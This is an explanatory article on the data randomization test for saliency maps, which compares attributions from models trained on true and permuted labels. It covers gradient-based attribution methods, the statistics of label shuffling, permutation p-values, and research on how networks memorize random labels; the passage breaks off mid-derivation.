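# The data randomization test for saliency methods: permuting training labels as a control

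## Saliency maps and the problem of checking them

The data randomization test evaluates saliency methods, which score each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. A researcher trains one model on correctly labelled examples and another of the same design on the same examples with shuffled labels, then checks whether the method's scores differ between the two models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., NeurIPS 2018) introduced the test, along with a companion test that replaces a model's trained weights with random ones.

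Saliency methods exist because neural networks give answers without reasons. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggest that seeing which part of an image led a network to predict a medical condition may help a doctor judge the network's strengths and weaknesses. Developers also use saliency methods to find out why a network makes mistakes. Both uses require the method to describe the network accurately, and that is difficult to check.

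### The classifier and the map

Most work on saliency concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image $x$, represented as a list of $d$ numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. It returns a score $S_c(x)$, called a logit, for each class $c$, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, but saliency methods usually start from the logit because a class's probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall.

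A saliency method takes the trained model, one image and usually one class, and returns a saliency map, which gives each input value a score. For colour images, a further step reduces the three scores at each pixel to one, for instance by adding them up or keeping the one with the largest absolute value. People usually view the result as a heat map beside the original image. Scores can be negative, which roughly means that the pixel counts against the class. The heat map can show positive and negative scores in different colours or show only their absolute values.

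### Seven saliency methods

The oldest and simplest of the seven is the **gradient**, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used to make maps for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A gradient saliency map measures, for each pixel, how much the class score would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. In a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

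The gradient approximates the score only near the input, so it can miss a feature's importance where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no importance, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

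**Gradient times input** multiplies each gradient value by the pixel's own value:

$$E_{\text{grad}\odot\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues explained in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016) that this product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. It does not solve the problem in the example above, since $2 \times 0$ is still 0.

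**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, does. It needs a baseline $\bar{x}$, an input that stands for the absence of any content, typically a black image. The method adds up the gradients at many points on the straight line from the baseline to the actual image, and multiplies the result by the distance between the two:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

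Integrated Gradients assigns each pixel its share of the change in score between the baseline and the image. In the example, as the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the change in the output. In general, the scores in the map add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input give the same map.

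Both formulas contain an input multiplier, a factor equal to the pixel's value or to its distance from the baseline. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out two side effects. If black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. A sharp edge in the photograph can also produce an edge in the map where the gradient has none. But the multiplier makes sense if importance means contribution to the total score, because in a linear model pixel $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$.

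**Guided Backpropagation** changes the way in which the gradient is computed. Ordinary backpropagation works from the output back to the input, one layer at a time, and at each ReLU it lets the signal through only where the number that entered the ReLU was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition, that the returning signal must itself be positive:

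$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the input to the ReLU in the forward pass, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal propagated back to it, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. This rule keeps the paths that raise the score and discards those that lower it, which produces much cleaner pictures. The result is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge.

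**Grad-CAM** works at a coarser scale. In a convolutional network, small filters sweep across the image, and each filter $k$ produces a grid of numbers $A^k$ that records how strongly it responded at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such layer, average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight for the filter, and then add up the weighted grids:

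$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The map marks the regions where the network found features that raise the class score. For VGG and AlexNet the grid is only 14 by 14, so enlarging the map to the size of the image produces a soft blob with no fine detail.

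To get the detail back, Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. This is **Guided Grad-CAM**:

$$E_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

It keeps the fine lines of Guided Backpropagation, but only inside the regions that Grad-CAM marks.

**SmoothGrad** is an add-on which works with any of the other methods. It makes $N$ copies of the image, adds different random noise $g_i$ to each, and averages the maps:

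$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues observed that the gradient at a pixel can vary widely between two images that look identical to a person, so an average over nearby images should be more informative than the gradient at a single image. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. A variant, VarGrad, takes the variance of the maps instead of the mean.

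### Why the maps are hard to check

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a trained network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, but the network returns only one score for the class being explained. Completeness gives one equation for all those unknowns, and infinitely many maps satisfy it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this point about feature scores in general in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, and add that importance has no rigorous mathematical definition.

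The second complaint is probably the more serious, because the difficulty remains even when the function is simple enough to understand by reading it. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 when the input moves from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, which determines the output. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, gives half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues, who offer the example, concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

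One way to check a saliency map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. But the altered image is unlike the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Another check measures how much of the map lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object, which assumes that the network uses the object. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues describe a car classifier that could rely on the highway in the background, since cars and highways tend to appear together. An accurate map for such a classifier would highlight the road and score poorly on the box test. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical check that distinguishes errors of the saliency method from errors of the model or artifacts of altering the image.

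Researchers mostly checked saliency maps by looking at them. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth, and they judge maps partly by whether the highlights fall on the object rather than the background. But a map that outlines a bird will persuade a viewer that the network recognised the bird by its outline, whether or not it did. The viewer already knows that the picture shows a bird and where the bird is. Adebayo and colleagues show that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, can produce a picture much like some saliency maps. Viewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject an accurate map. The speckle in a raw gradient map looks like an error, but Smilkov and colleagues allow that the network might really rely on those scattered pixels.

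An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues provides some direct evidence that a more attractive saliency map is not always more informative. They took images containing objects of exactly two categories, made a map for each category, and asked 43 online workers which category a given map depicted. The workers were right 44.44 per cent of the time with Guided Backpropagation, which is no better than chance. They were right 53.33 per cent of the time with Deconvolution, an older, related method that the researchers considered less attractive, and 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. The experiment measured only whether people could tell which class a map belonged to, not whether the map was right about the network.

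A saliency map is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect to matter, and faithful if it matches what the model uses, even if that looks odd. Selvaraju and colleagues define faithfulness similarly, as the ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. They note that a perfectly faithful explanation might have to be a description of the whole model, which nobody could read.

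An implausible map can be valuable because it can expose a bias in what the model learned. In the same paper, the researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and it reached 82 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90 per cent. That improvement is some independent evidence for the maps, which a user who only looks at a map does not have.

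Selvaraju and colleagues also tried to measure faithfulness directly by covering patches of 2,510 images and comparing the changes in class score with each method's maps. None of the rank correlations (where 1 means perfect agreement in ordering) was high: 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. More importantly, this test also scores pixels by altering the image, so it has the same problem with unnatural pictures.

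Because saliency maps are hard to check empirically, Sundararajan and colleagues started from axioms instead. One axiom requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical maps. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to meet certain requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work produced counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four new characterizations in their place. Axioms rule out some formulas, but Wang and colleagues caution that a method can satisfy them and still not give a useful explanation.

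### The idea of the test

Adebayo and colleagues returned to experiment, using a test that does not require anyone to know the correct map. If a method's maps depend on what a model has learned, they should differ between two models that have learned different things. Training one model on the true labels and another on shuffled labels produces such a pair, because only the true labels have a real relationship to the images for a model to learn. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a set of CT scans, each with a diagnosis. If a new model trained on randomly reassigned diagnoses produces the same explanations as before, then those explanations did not explain anything about the relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis, however sensible they looked to a radiologist.

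## How the test works: retraining on permuted labels

The test compares a true-label model, which is the one a researcher would train anyway, with a permuted-label model, its counterpart with shuffled labels. The steps are:

1. Shuffle the labels of the whole training set.
2. Train a fresh network of the same architecture on the new pairs until it gets more than 95 per cent of the training labels right.
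3. Check that its accuracy on test images, which keep their true labels, is no better than guessing.
4. Compute saliency maps from both models for the same test images.
5. Compare the two maps of each image, by eye and with a similarity measure.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains images of clothing. On each dataset they used a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, in which every pixel feeds into every unit of the first layer. With the true MNIST labels, these reached 99.2 and 98.7 per cent test accuracy respectively. They did not run the test on ImageNet, although they used an ImageNet model for the companion test with random weights. Later work has kept the same procedure. For example, *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023), which proposes a newer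 saliency method, uses the same 95 per cent threshold and check on test accuracy.

### What the shuffle keeps and what it removes

For a training set of $N$ image-label pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the researcher draws a random reordering $\pi$ of the numbers 1 to $N$ and trains the permuted-label model on the pairs $(x_i, y_{\pi(i)})$. The images, the number of labels in each class, the architecture and the training procedure all stay the same.

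The shuffle removes the dependence of the label on the image. If a share $q_c$ of the training labels belongs to class $c$, then after the shuffle any image, whatever it shows, has the label $c$ with probability

$$P(y_{\pi(i)} = c \mid x_i) = q_c$$

Permuting the labels makes a picture of a 3 about as likely to be labeled 8 as 3. The pictures don't change, so the 3s still look alike and the background is still black. A network can learn some of these regularities whatever the labels are, so a model trained on permuted labels differs from an untrained one.

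The test must shuffle labels across individual examples rather than rename whole classes. If every 3 became an 8 and every 8 became a 3, the test would be useless because a network would learn the digits just as well under their new names.

### Labels that stay correct by luck

A random shuffle gives some images their own class back. Images of class $c$ make up a share $q_c$ of the data, and each of them draws its new label from a pool in which a share $q_c$ of the labels is $c$. The expected number of correct labels is therefore

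$$N \sum_c q_c^2$$

In a dataset of 60,000 images split equally among ten classes, a random permutation of the labels leaves an average of 60,000 × 10 × 0.1², or 6,000, images with their original label. The standard deviation across shuffles is about 73.

The shuffle leaves about 6,000 digits correctly labelled, which would be enough to train a decent classifier if someone picked them out, but nothing marks which labels are correct. The 6,000 images labelled 3 include about 600 real 3s and about 600 of each other digit, so an image of a 3 has about a one in ten chance of being labelled 3 and the same chance of being labelled 8. The counts will not be exactly 600, and a network could exploit the imbalances in one particular shuffle to do very slightly better than chance on the training set. But those imbalances are as likely to favour any given wrong class as the right one.

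*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) contains a similar argument about the training gradient. In the last layer, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is an average over examples, and it is large when examples with the same label activate the same features. When the labels are random, the contributions of different examples cancel, so in a large data set this part is almost zero at the start of training. Labels that happen to be correct by chance go into the same average. Measurements on a network trained on a mixture of intact and permuted examples agreed with this argument. Early in training, the label-dependent gradient from the intact examples was much larger than that from the permuted ones.

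Removing the labels that happen to stay correct after permutation would make the control worse. A picture of a 3 could then never carry the label 3, so its content would rule out one of the ten labels. A network could learn this as a general rule, and it would then score below chance on the test images.

When the classes are unequal in size, more labels stay correct by chance after permutation. If 90 per cent of a set of scans are healthy and 10 per cent show a disease, then on average 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, keep the correct label. The permuted labels are still unrelated to the scans, because every scan, healthy or diseased, has a 90 per cent chance of being labelled "healthy".

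### Other ways to randomize the data

Adebayo and colleagues took the idea of shuffling labels from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues wanted to know why networks perform well on new data even though they have enough capacity to memorize their training data. Zhang and colleagues tried several kinds of randomization, mostly on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but not every kind would work as a test of saliency methods.

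The closest alternative to permuting the labels is to draw a random class for each image independently. With ten equal classes, this makes almost no difference, since each class ends up within a couple of hundred images of its original size. It would matter for the scans, because drawing "healthy" or "diseased" with equal probability would turn a 90:10 split into 50:50. The maps might then change because disease had become common in the training data, rather than because the labels had lost their meaning. A permutation rules this out by keeping the class counts exactly the same.

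Randomizing only some of the labels is a bigger departure. Zhang and colleagues replaced each label with a random class with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$ and ten classes, 55 per cent of the labels are still correct, because half are untouched and a tenth of the rest are assigned the right class by chance. These correct labels carry a signal, since pictures of a given class have the right label far more often than any other. Zhang and colleagues found that networks learned the remaining signal while memorizing the noise, and that test error rose steadily with $p$ until it reached 90 per cent, the rate for random guessing. A catalogue of explanation tests from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists randomizing a subset of the labels as a variant of the data randomization test. However, a model trained with half its labels intact may use much the same features as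 the true-label model. Similar maps would then be correct and should not count against the method.

Zhang and colleagues also randomized the images. In one experiment they applied the same rearrangement of pixels to every image in the training and test sets, which removed the edges and shapes but left the label dependent on the input. In others they rearranged each image differently or replaced it with noise, and the networks still fitted the training data. Changing the images is unsuitable for the data randomization test because the two models would no longer suit the same test inputs, and any difference between their saliency maps could come from the images rather than the labels.

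### Why the second model has to fit its labels

When the classes are balanced, the 95 per cent threshold for training accuracy excludes networks that have barely moved from their random starting weights and networks that give every image the same answer. A barely trained network would probably produce different maps from a fully trained one, but the companion test with random weights measures that difference. To pass the threshold with 60,000 training images, a network must reproduce more than 57,000 arbitrary labels, which it cannot do without responding to the details of individual images. Both models in the comparison are then properly trained, and they differ mainly in whether their labels were meaningful.

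The test only works if the researcher shuffles the labels once, before training starts. Zhang and colleagues point out that their random labels stayed the same from one pass through the data to the next, so the network began to fit them after several passes. If the researcher reshuffled before each pass, the network would have no fixed labels to memorize.

Networks can usually fit random labels. On CIFAR10, the architectures that Zhang and colleagues tested reached between 99.34 and 100 per cent training accuracy on random labels, with no change to the training settings. However, AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting. On ImageNet, with over a million random labels from 1,000 classes, the Inception v3 network reached 95.20 per cent, just above the 2018 threshold. With weight decay and similar measures,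 it reached about 90 per cent.

A researcher whose network stalls has to relax such measures, and should then retrain the true-label model with the same settings so that the two models differ only in their labels. Early stopping can also end training too soon, because many training programs halt when accuracy on held-out images stops improving, and with permuted labels it never improves.

The threshold also needs adjusting when one class dominates. If 96 per cent of scans are healthy, a network that predicts "healthy" for every scan passes a 95 per cent threshold without fitting anything. A better check in that case is how many of the rare labels the network reproduces.

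Checking test accuracy mostly guards against mistakes. If a programming error left some images paired with their original labels, the network would learn from them and beat chance on new images. With ten equal classes and 10,000 test images, chance is 10 per cent, give or take about 0.6 of a percentage point. The networks of Zhang and colleagues scored between 9.78 and 10.61 per cent after fitting random labels. The expected accuracy is higher when the classes are unequal. If 90 per cent of scans are healthy, a permuted-label model that answers "healthy" for 90 per cent of them, regardless of which ones are healthy, will be right 82 per cent of the time. Someone who assumed that chance was 50 per cent because there are two classes would wrongly conclude that the shuffle had failed.

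### Which class score to explain

Most saliency methods explain the score of one class, so a researcher has to pick a class for each model. The choice hardly matters for the true-label model on MNIST, because its predicted class is the true class for about 99 images in 100. But the permuted-label model could predict any digit for a new picture of a 0, and its prediction will match the true-label model's only about one time in ten.

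Adebayo and colleagues take the gradient from the logit of "a particular class", but do not say which class they chose for the permuted-label model. Neither of the two obvious choices is fully satisfactory.

One option is to explain each model's own prediction, since people generally want to know why a model gave the answer it did. But for nine images in ten, the two maps would then explain different classes, and maps can differ between classes even within a single network. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows this for gradient times input on one MNIST network. The maps for the logits "7" and "5" give positive scores to pixels one would expect in those digits and negative scores to pixels one would expect to be blank. So a method could appear to respond to the training labels when it was only responding to the change in which output was explained.

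The other candidate is to explain the same class in both models, for instance the true class of the test image. That removes the switch, but the two outputs have little in common beyond their label. The output "0" responds to the shape of a zero in the true-label model, but in the permuted-label model it responds to whatever helped the network pick out the 6,000 training images that were randomly assigned the label 0. For most test images, the permuted-label model also does not predict the true class, so the map may show mainly evidence against it. Grad-CAM, which discards negative values in its last step, could return a blank map.

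A fixed class is probably the better default, since then only the training labels vary between the two maps. The write-up should state which option was used, because two groups could test the same method on the same data and get different results for this reason alone. A researcher can quickly check how much the choice matters by computing maps for two different classes from the true-label model and comparing them. If they differ as much as the maps from the two models do, then a test that explains each model's own prediction cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the class. The choice should matter less for Guided Backpropagation, because people could not tell from its maps which of two classes it was explaining.

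### Earlier controls that permute labels

Statisticians shuffled labels long before anyone did so with neural networks. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace permutation tests to R. A. Fisher in 1935. A researcher calculates a statistic from the real data, such as the difference between two group averages, then shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates the statistic after each shuffle. If the labels have nothing to do with the measurements, the real value should look like the shuffled values. Fisher assumed the researcher would try every possible shuffle, which is impractical for all but small data sets. In 1957, Meyer Dwass examined using a random selection of shuffles, which is now the normal practice.

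Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, study the same procedure for classifiers. The statistic measures how well the classifier performs, and the researcher repeats the training on data with permuted labels to see what performance arises without any real class structure. They note that computational biologists had already used this test extensively. The test is needed in that field because a classifier trained on thousands of gene measurements from a few dozen patients can appear to perform well by chance.

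Altmann and colleagues came closer to the data randomization test in *Permutation importance* (2010), because they permuted labels to check importance scores. They studied random forests, which combine many decision trees and can rank input variables by importance. The ranking is known to favour categorical variables with many categories, which offer a tree more ways to split the data. To correct this bias, they permuted the labels repeatedly, fitted a new forest each time, and recorded how much importance each variable received when the labels were unrelated to the inputs. A variable's real importance counts only to the extent that it stands out from those values. The main difference from the 2018 test is that Altmann and colleagues used the permuted runs to correct individual scores, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used one to judge the method as a whole.

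Researchers use a related control when they probe language models. A probe is a small classifier trained on a larger model's internal representations, for example to predict whether a word is a noun or a verb. A probe may succeed because the representations contain that information or because the probe learned the task by itself. To distinguish these, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random tags.

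Their results show how much a control like this can change the interpretation of an experiment. On representations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe and a small neural network tagged parts of speech almost equally well, with 97.2 and 97.3 per cent accuracy. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2 per cent and the neural network 92.8 per cent. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the neural network, so the neural network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also affected a comparison between two ELMo layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, at 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4.

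Control tasks randomize labels differently from the data randomization test. Hewitt and Liang assign a random tag to each distinct word, and every occurrence of the word gets that tag, so a probe that memorizes the tags will do well on new sentences made of familiar words. After a full permutation, every example has its own arbitrary label, and memorizing the training set does not help with new images. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for this regularity. A lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them by returning the stored tag for a familiar word and the most common tag for a new one. The resulting task also does not look much like natural language. The objection does not seem to have ended the practice, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, still presents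 control tasks as a baseline for probes.

### Why the test gives no p-value

The data randomization test checks whether saliency maps depend on the labels. Adebayo and colleagues say that their method derives from the idea of a statistical randomization test, but they did not carry out such a test in the usual sense and report no p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In a permutation test, the null hypothesis is normally that the labels and the data are unrelated. There is no need to test that for MNIST, where the labels obviously depend on the images.

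A researcher could still build a proper significance test around it. With $B$ permuted runs, of which $b$ give a result at least as extreme as the real labels, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

The extra 1 in each place counts the run with the real labels. If the null hypothesis is true, that run is one of $B + 1$ equivalent runs and is equally likely to have any rank among them. Phipson and Smyth explain that the more intuitive formula, $b/B$, makes p-values too small. With 20 permutations and a 5 per cent threshold, it produces false positives 9.5 per cent of the time. It can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which a finite number of shuffles can't justify. In an example with 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, they calculate that about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had a real effect.

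Adebayo and colleagues describe one permuted-label model for each combination of architecture and data set. With $B$ permuted-label models, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B + 1)$, so a single model cannot give a p-value below 1/2, however different the maps look. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 retrainings, and with exactly 19, every one must give a less extreme result than the real labels do. *Surrogate time series*, which covers testing measurements over time against randomized copies, gives the same minimum of 19, or 39 if a deviation in either direction would count.

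Testing more images cannot replace retraining more times. Comparing saliency maps on 10,000 images gives a precise average for one pair of models, but every comparison depends on the same label shuffle and the same two training runs. A different shuffle or different random starting weights might shift all 10,000 results together.

The significance test also needs a statistic that is comparable across real and permuted labels, such as similarity to a fixed reference model. The researcher trains one true-label model as the reference and a second from different random starting weights, then measures how similar the second model's maps are to the reference maps. The researcher does the same for each of the 19 permuted-label models. If all 19 are less similar to the reference than the second true-label model is, the p-value is 0.05. Training all 21 networks takes little compute for MNIST but a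 great deal for ImageNet.

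## What a network learns from permuted labels

A difference between the two models' maps is hard to interpret without knowing what the permuted-label model has learned. That model has to memorize its training labels, but it is a separate question how it does so and how much of what it learns is also learned by the true-label model. Most research on these questions assigned each image a random label instead of permuting the existing labels. The two methods differ little when there are ten classes of equal size.

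### Fitting labels that carry no information

Zhang and colleagues trained networks of modest size on CIFAR10 with random labels. The table gives their results for training without weight decay or random cropping.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
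| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so even the smallest of these networks has about 24 parameters per image. Far fewer are enough in principle, because Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ parameters can represent any labelling of $n$ inputs with $d$ values each. For the 60,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels, that is 120,784 parameters. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training found them in the experiments.

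With random labels, the training loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The networks started to fit images of pure noise sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to give different labels because they are further apart from one another than photographs of the same category are. If that is right, much of what a permuted-label model learns is how to tell similar images apart. Two nearly identical 3s may be labeled 8 and 1, so the network has to respond to small differences that a true-label model can ignore.

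Nobody has fully explained why networks that can memorize permuted labels generalize when the labels are real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the random-label experiments as a puzzle for learning theory.

### How memorizing differs from learning real classes

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. In one experiment they trained a multilayer perceptron for one pass through the data, 100 times with different starting weights and data orderings, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. Some examples were consistently easy and others consistently hard when the labels were true, but the examples differed much less in difficulty when the labels were random.

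With real images and random labels, examples still differed from one another more than chance would predict. When Arpit and colleagues replaced the images with noise, the differences matched chance. They conclude that a network trained on random labels makes some use of patterns that images share. The first-layer filters of a convolutional network trained on randomly labelled CIFAR10 images showed visible structure, which supports this conclusion.

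Arpit and colleagues also measured how easily a small change to an image alters the prediction. They call an image $x$ a critical sample if a nearby image $\hat{x}$ gets a different predicted class:

$$\arg\max_i S_i(x) \neq \arg\max_j S_j(\hat{x}) \quad \text{with} \quad \|x - \hat{x}\|_\infty \leq r$$

The condition on the right means that no pixel may change by more than $r$, with $r$ set to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. The critical sample ratio is the share of images for which a search finds such a neighbour. On held-out CIFAR10 images, the ratio was much higher for a convolutional network trained on random labels than for one trained on true labels. The ratio also rose gradually during training before levelling off.

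A high ratio does not have to mean large gradients. Suppose that $S_a$ is the highest logit and $S_b$ the next highest. To a first approximation, changing every pixel by up to $r$ can flip the prediction from $a$ to $b$ only if

$$r\,\|\nabla_x (S_a - S_b)\|_1 \geq S_a - S_b$$

The prediction is therefore fragile if the gradient on the left is large or the gap between the logits on the right is small. A permuted-label model could well have small gaps on new images, since its training does not determine which class those images should get.

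The same paper also measures loss-sensitivity, which is how much a change to one training image would affect the loss later in training, through the weight updates that the image causes. Only some of the images had a strong influence when the data were real, but almost all of them did when the data were random. However, Arpit and colleagues describe this experiment as a comparison with random inputs, and it provides little evidence about how a finished network responds to a pixel, which is what a saliency map is meant to show.

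### The size of the gradients

Many saliency methods display gradients or build on them, so it matters whether memorizing makes gradients larger. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) provide the most direct comparison in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained pairs of fully connected networks on CIFAR10 that were set up identically except that one had true labels and the other random labels, and they kept the pairs in which both networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy. For each network they computed the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of each class probability with respect to each pixel, and averaged its overall size across test images. Training on random labels was associated with larger Jacobians.

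Their result concerns probabilities, whereas saliency methods usually start from logits. The two gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

where $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$. When a network is almost certain of a class, $p_c$ is close to 1 and the bracket is close to zero, however steep the logits are. With two classes, the same logit gradients produce a probability gradient about 24 times larger at 60 per cent confidence than at 99 per cent. If the networks with random labels were less confident on test images, that alone could explain some of the difference. Novak and colleagues mention that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well, but they give no figures for it.

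A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and its gradient is constant within each. As an image was shifted gradually sideways, networks trained on random labels switched pieces more often than those trained on true labels, so their gradients probably change more between similar images. This may matter more for a plain gradient map, which uses the gradient at a single point, than for SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, which average gradients over many points.

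Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR10 and measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels throughout training. With random labels, the gradients were small for several epochs, which they call a hunting stage, and became large once the network started to fit the labels. But the gradient of the loss also depends on how wrong the network currently is, so these curves do not show how large the logit gradients are in a trained model.

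Findings differ on how random labels affect the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a network's output can change anywhere. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that the constant falls steadily as the share of random labels rises from 0 to 1, which seems to be the opposite of what Novak and colleagues found. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that the effect depends on the network's capacity, which could explain the difference. If a network cannot fit the noise, it does best by making the same prediction for every input, so its gradient is zero. The accuracy threshold in the data randomization test normally rules out such networks.

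A network can memorize random labels without having steep gradients. In *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), a network whose design limits its Lipschitz constant fitted random labels on CIFAR-100. Such a network can do this as long as training images with different labels are far enough apart. Gradients also depend on the network's width. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020), two-layer networks memorized random labels for $n$ random inputs of dimension $d$. As $d$ grew, the largest gradient across 1,000 new points stayed roughly constant in networks with $n$ hidden units but grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ in those with only $10n/d$.

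A model with an architecture like the one Novak and colleagues used will probably have larger probability gradients when trained on permuted labels than when trained on true labels, but this is not a general rule. These measurements don't show where in the image the gradients are large, which is what a saliency map is supposed to show. A uniform increase in gradient size would not be visible in a heat map that rescales each image to the same range of colours.

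### How the first layer aligns with the images

The most detailed account is *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020), whose main result is about covariance. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ of a set of images records how each pair of pixels varies together. Its eigenvectors, or principal components, are uncorrelated patterns of pixels, such as overall brightness or a change from light to dark across the image. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its pattern. In 5 by 5 patches of CIFAR10 images, the strongest pattern has a variance of 12.3 and the next has 1.45.

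Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight vector $w$, so these weight vectors also have a covariance matrix, $\Sigma_w$. Proposition 1 assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_x$, that the starting weights favour no direction, and that the labels are independent of the inputs. If $w$ is the weight vector of a randomly chosen first-layer unit after training, then

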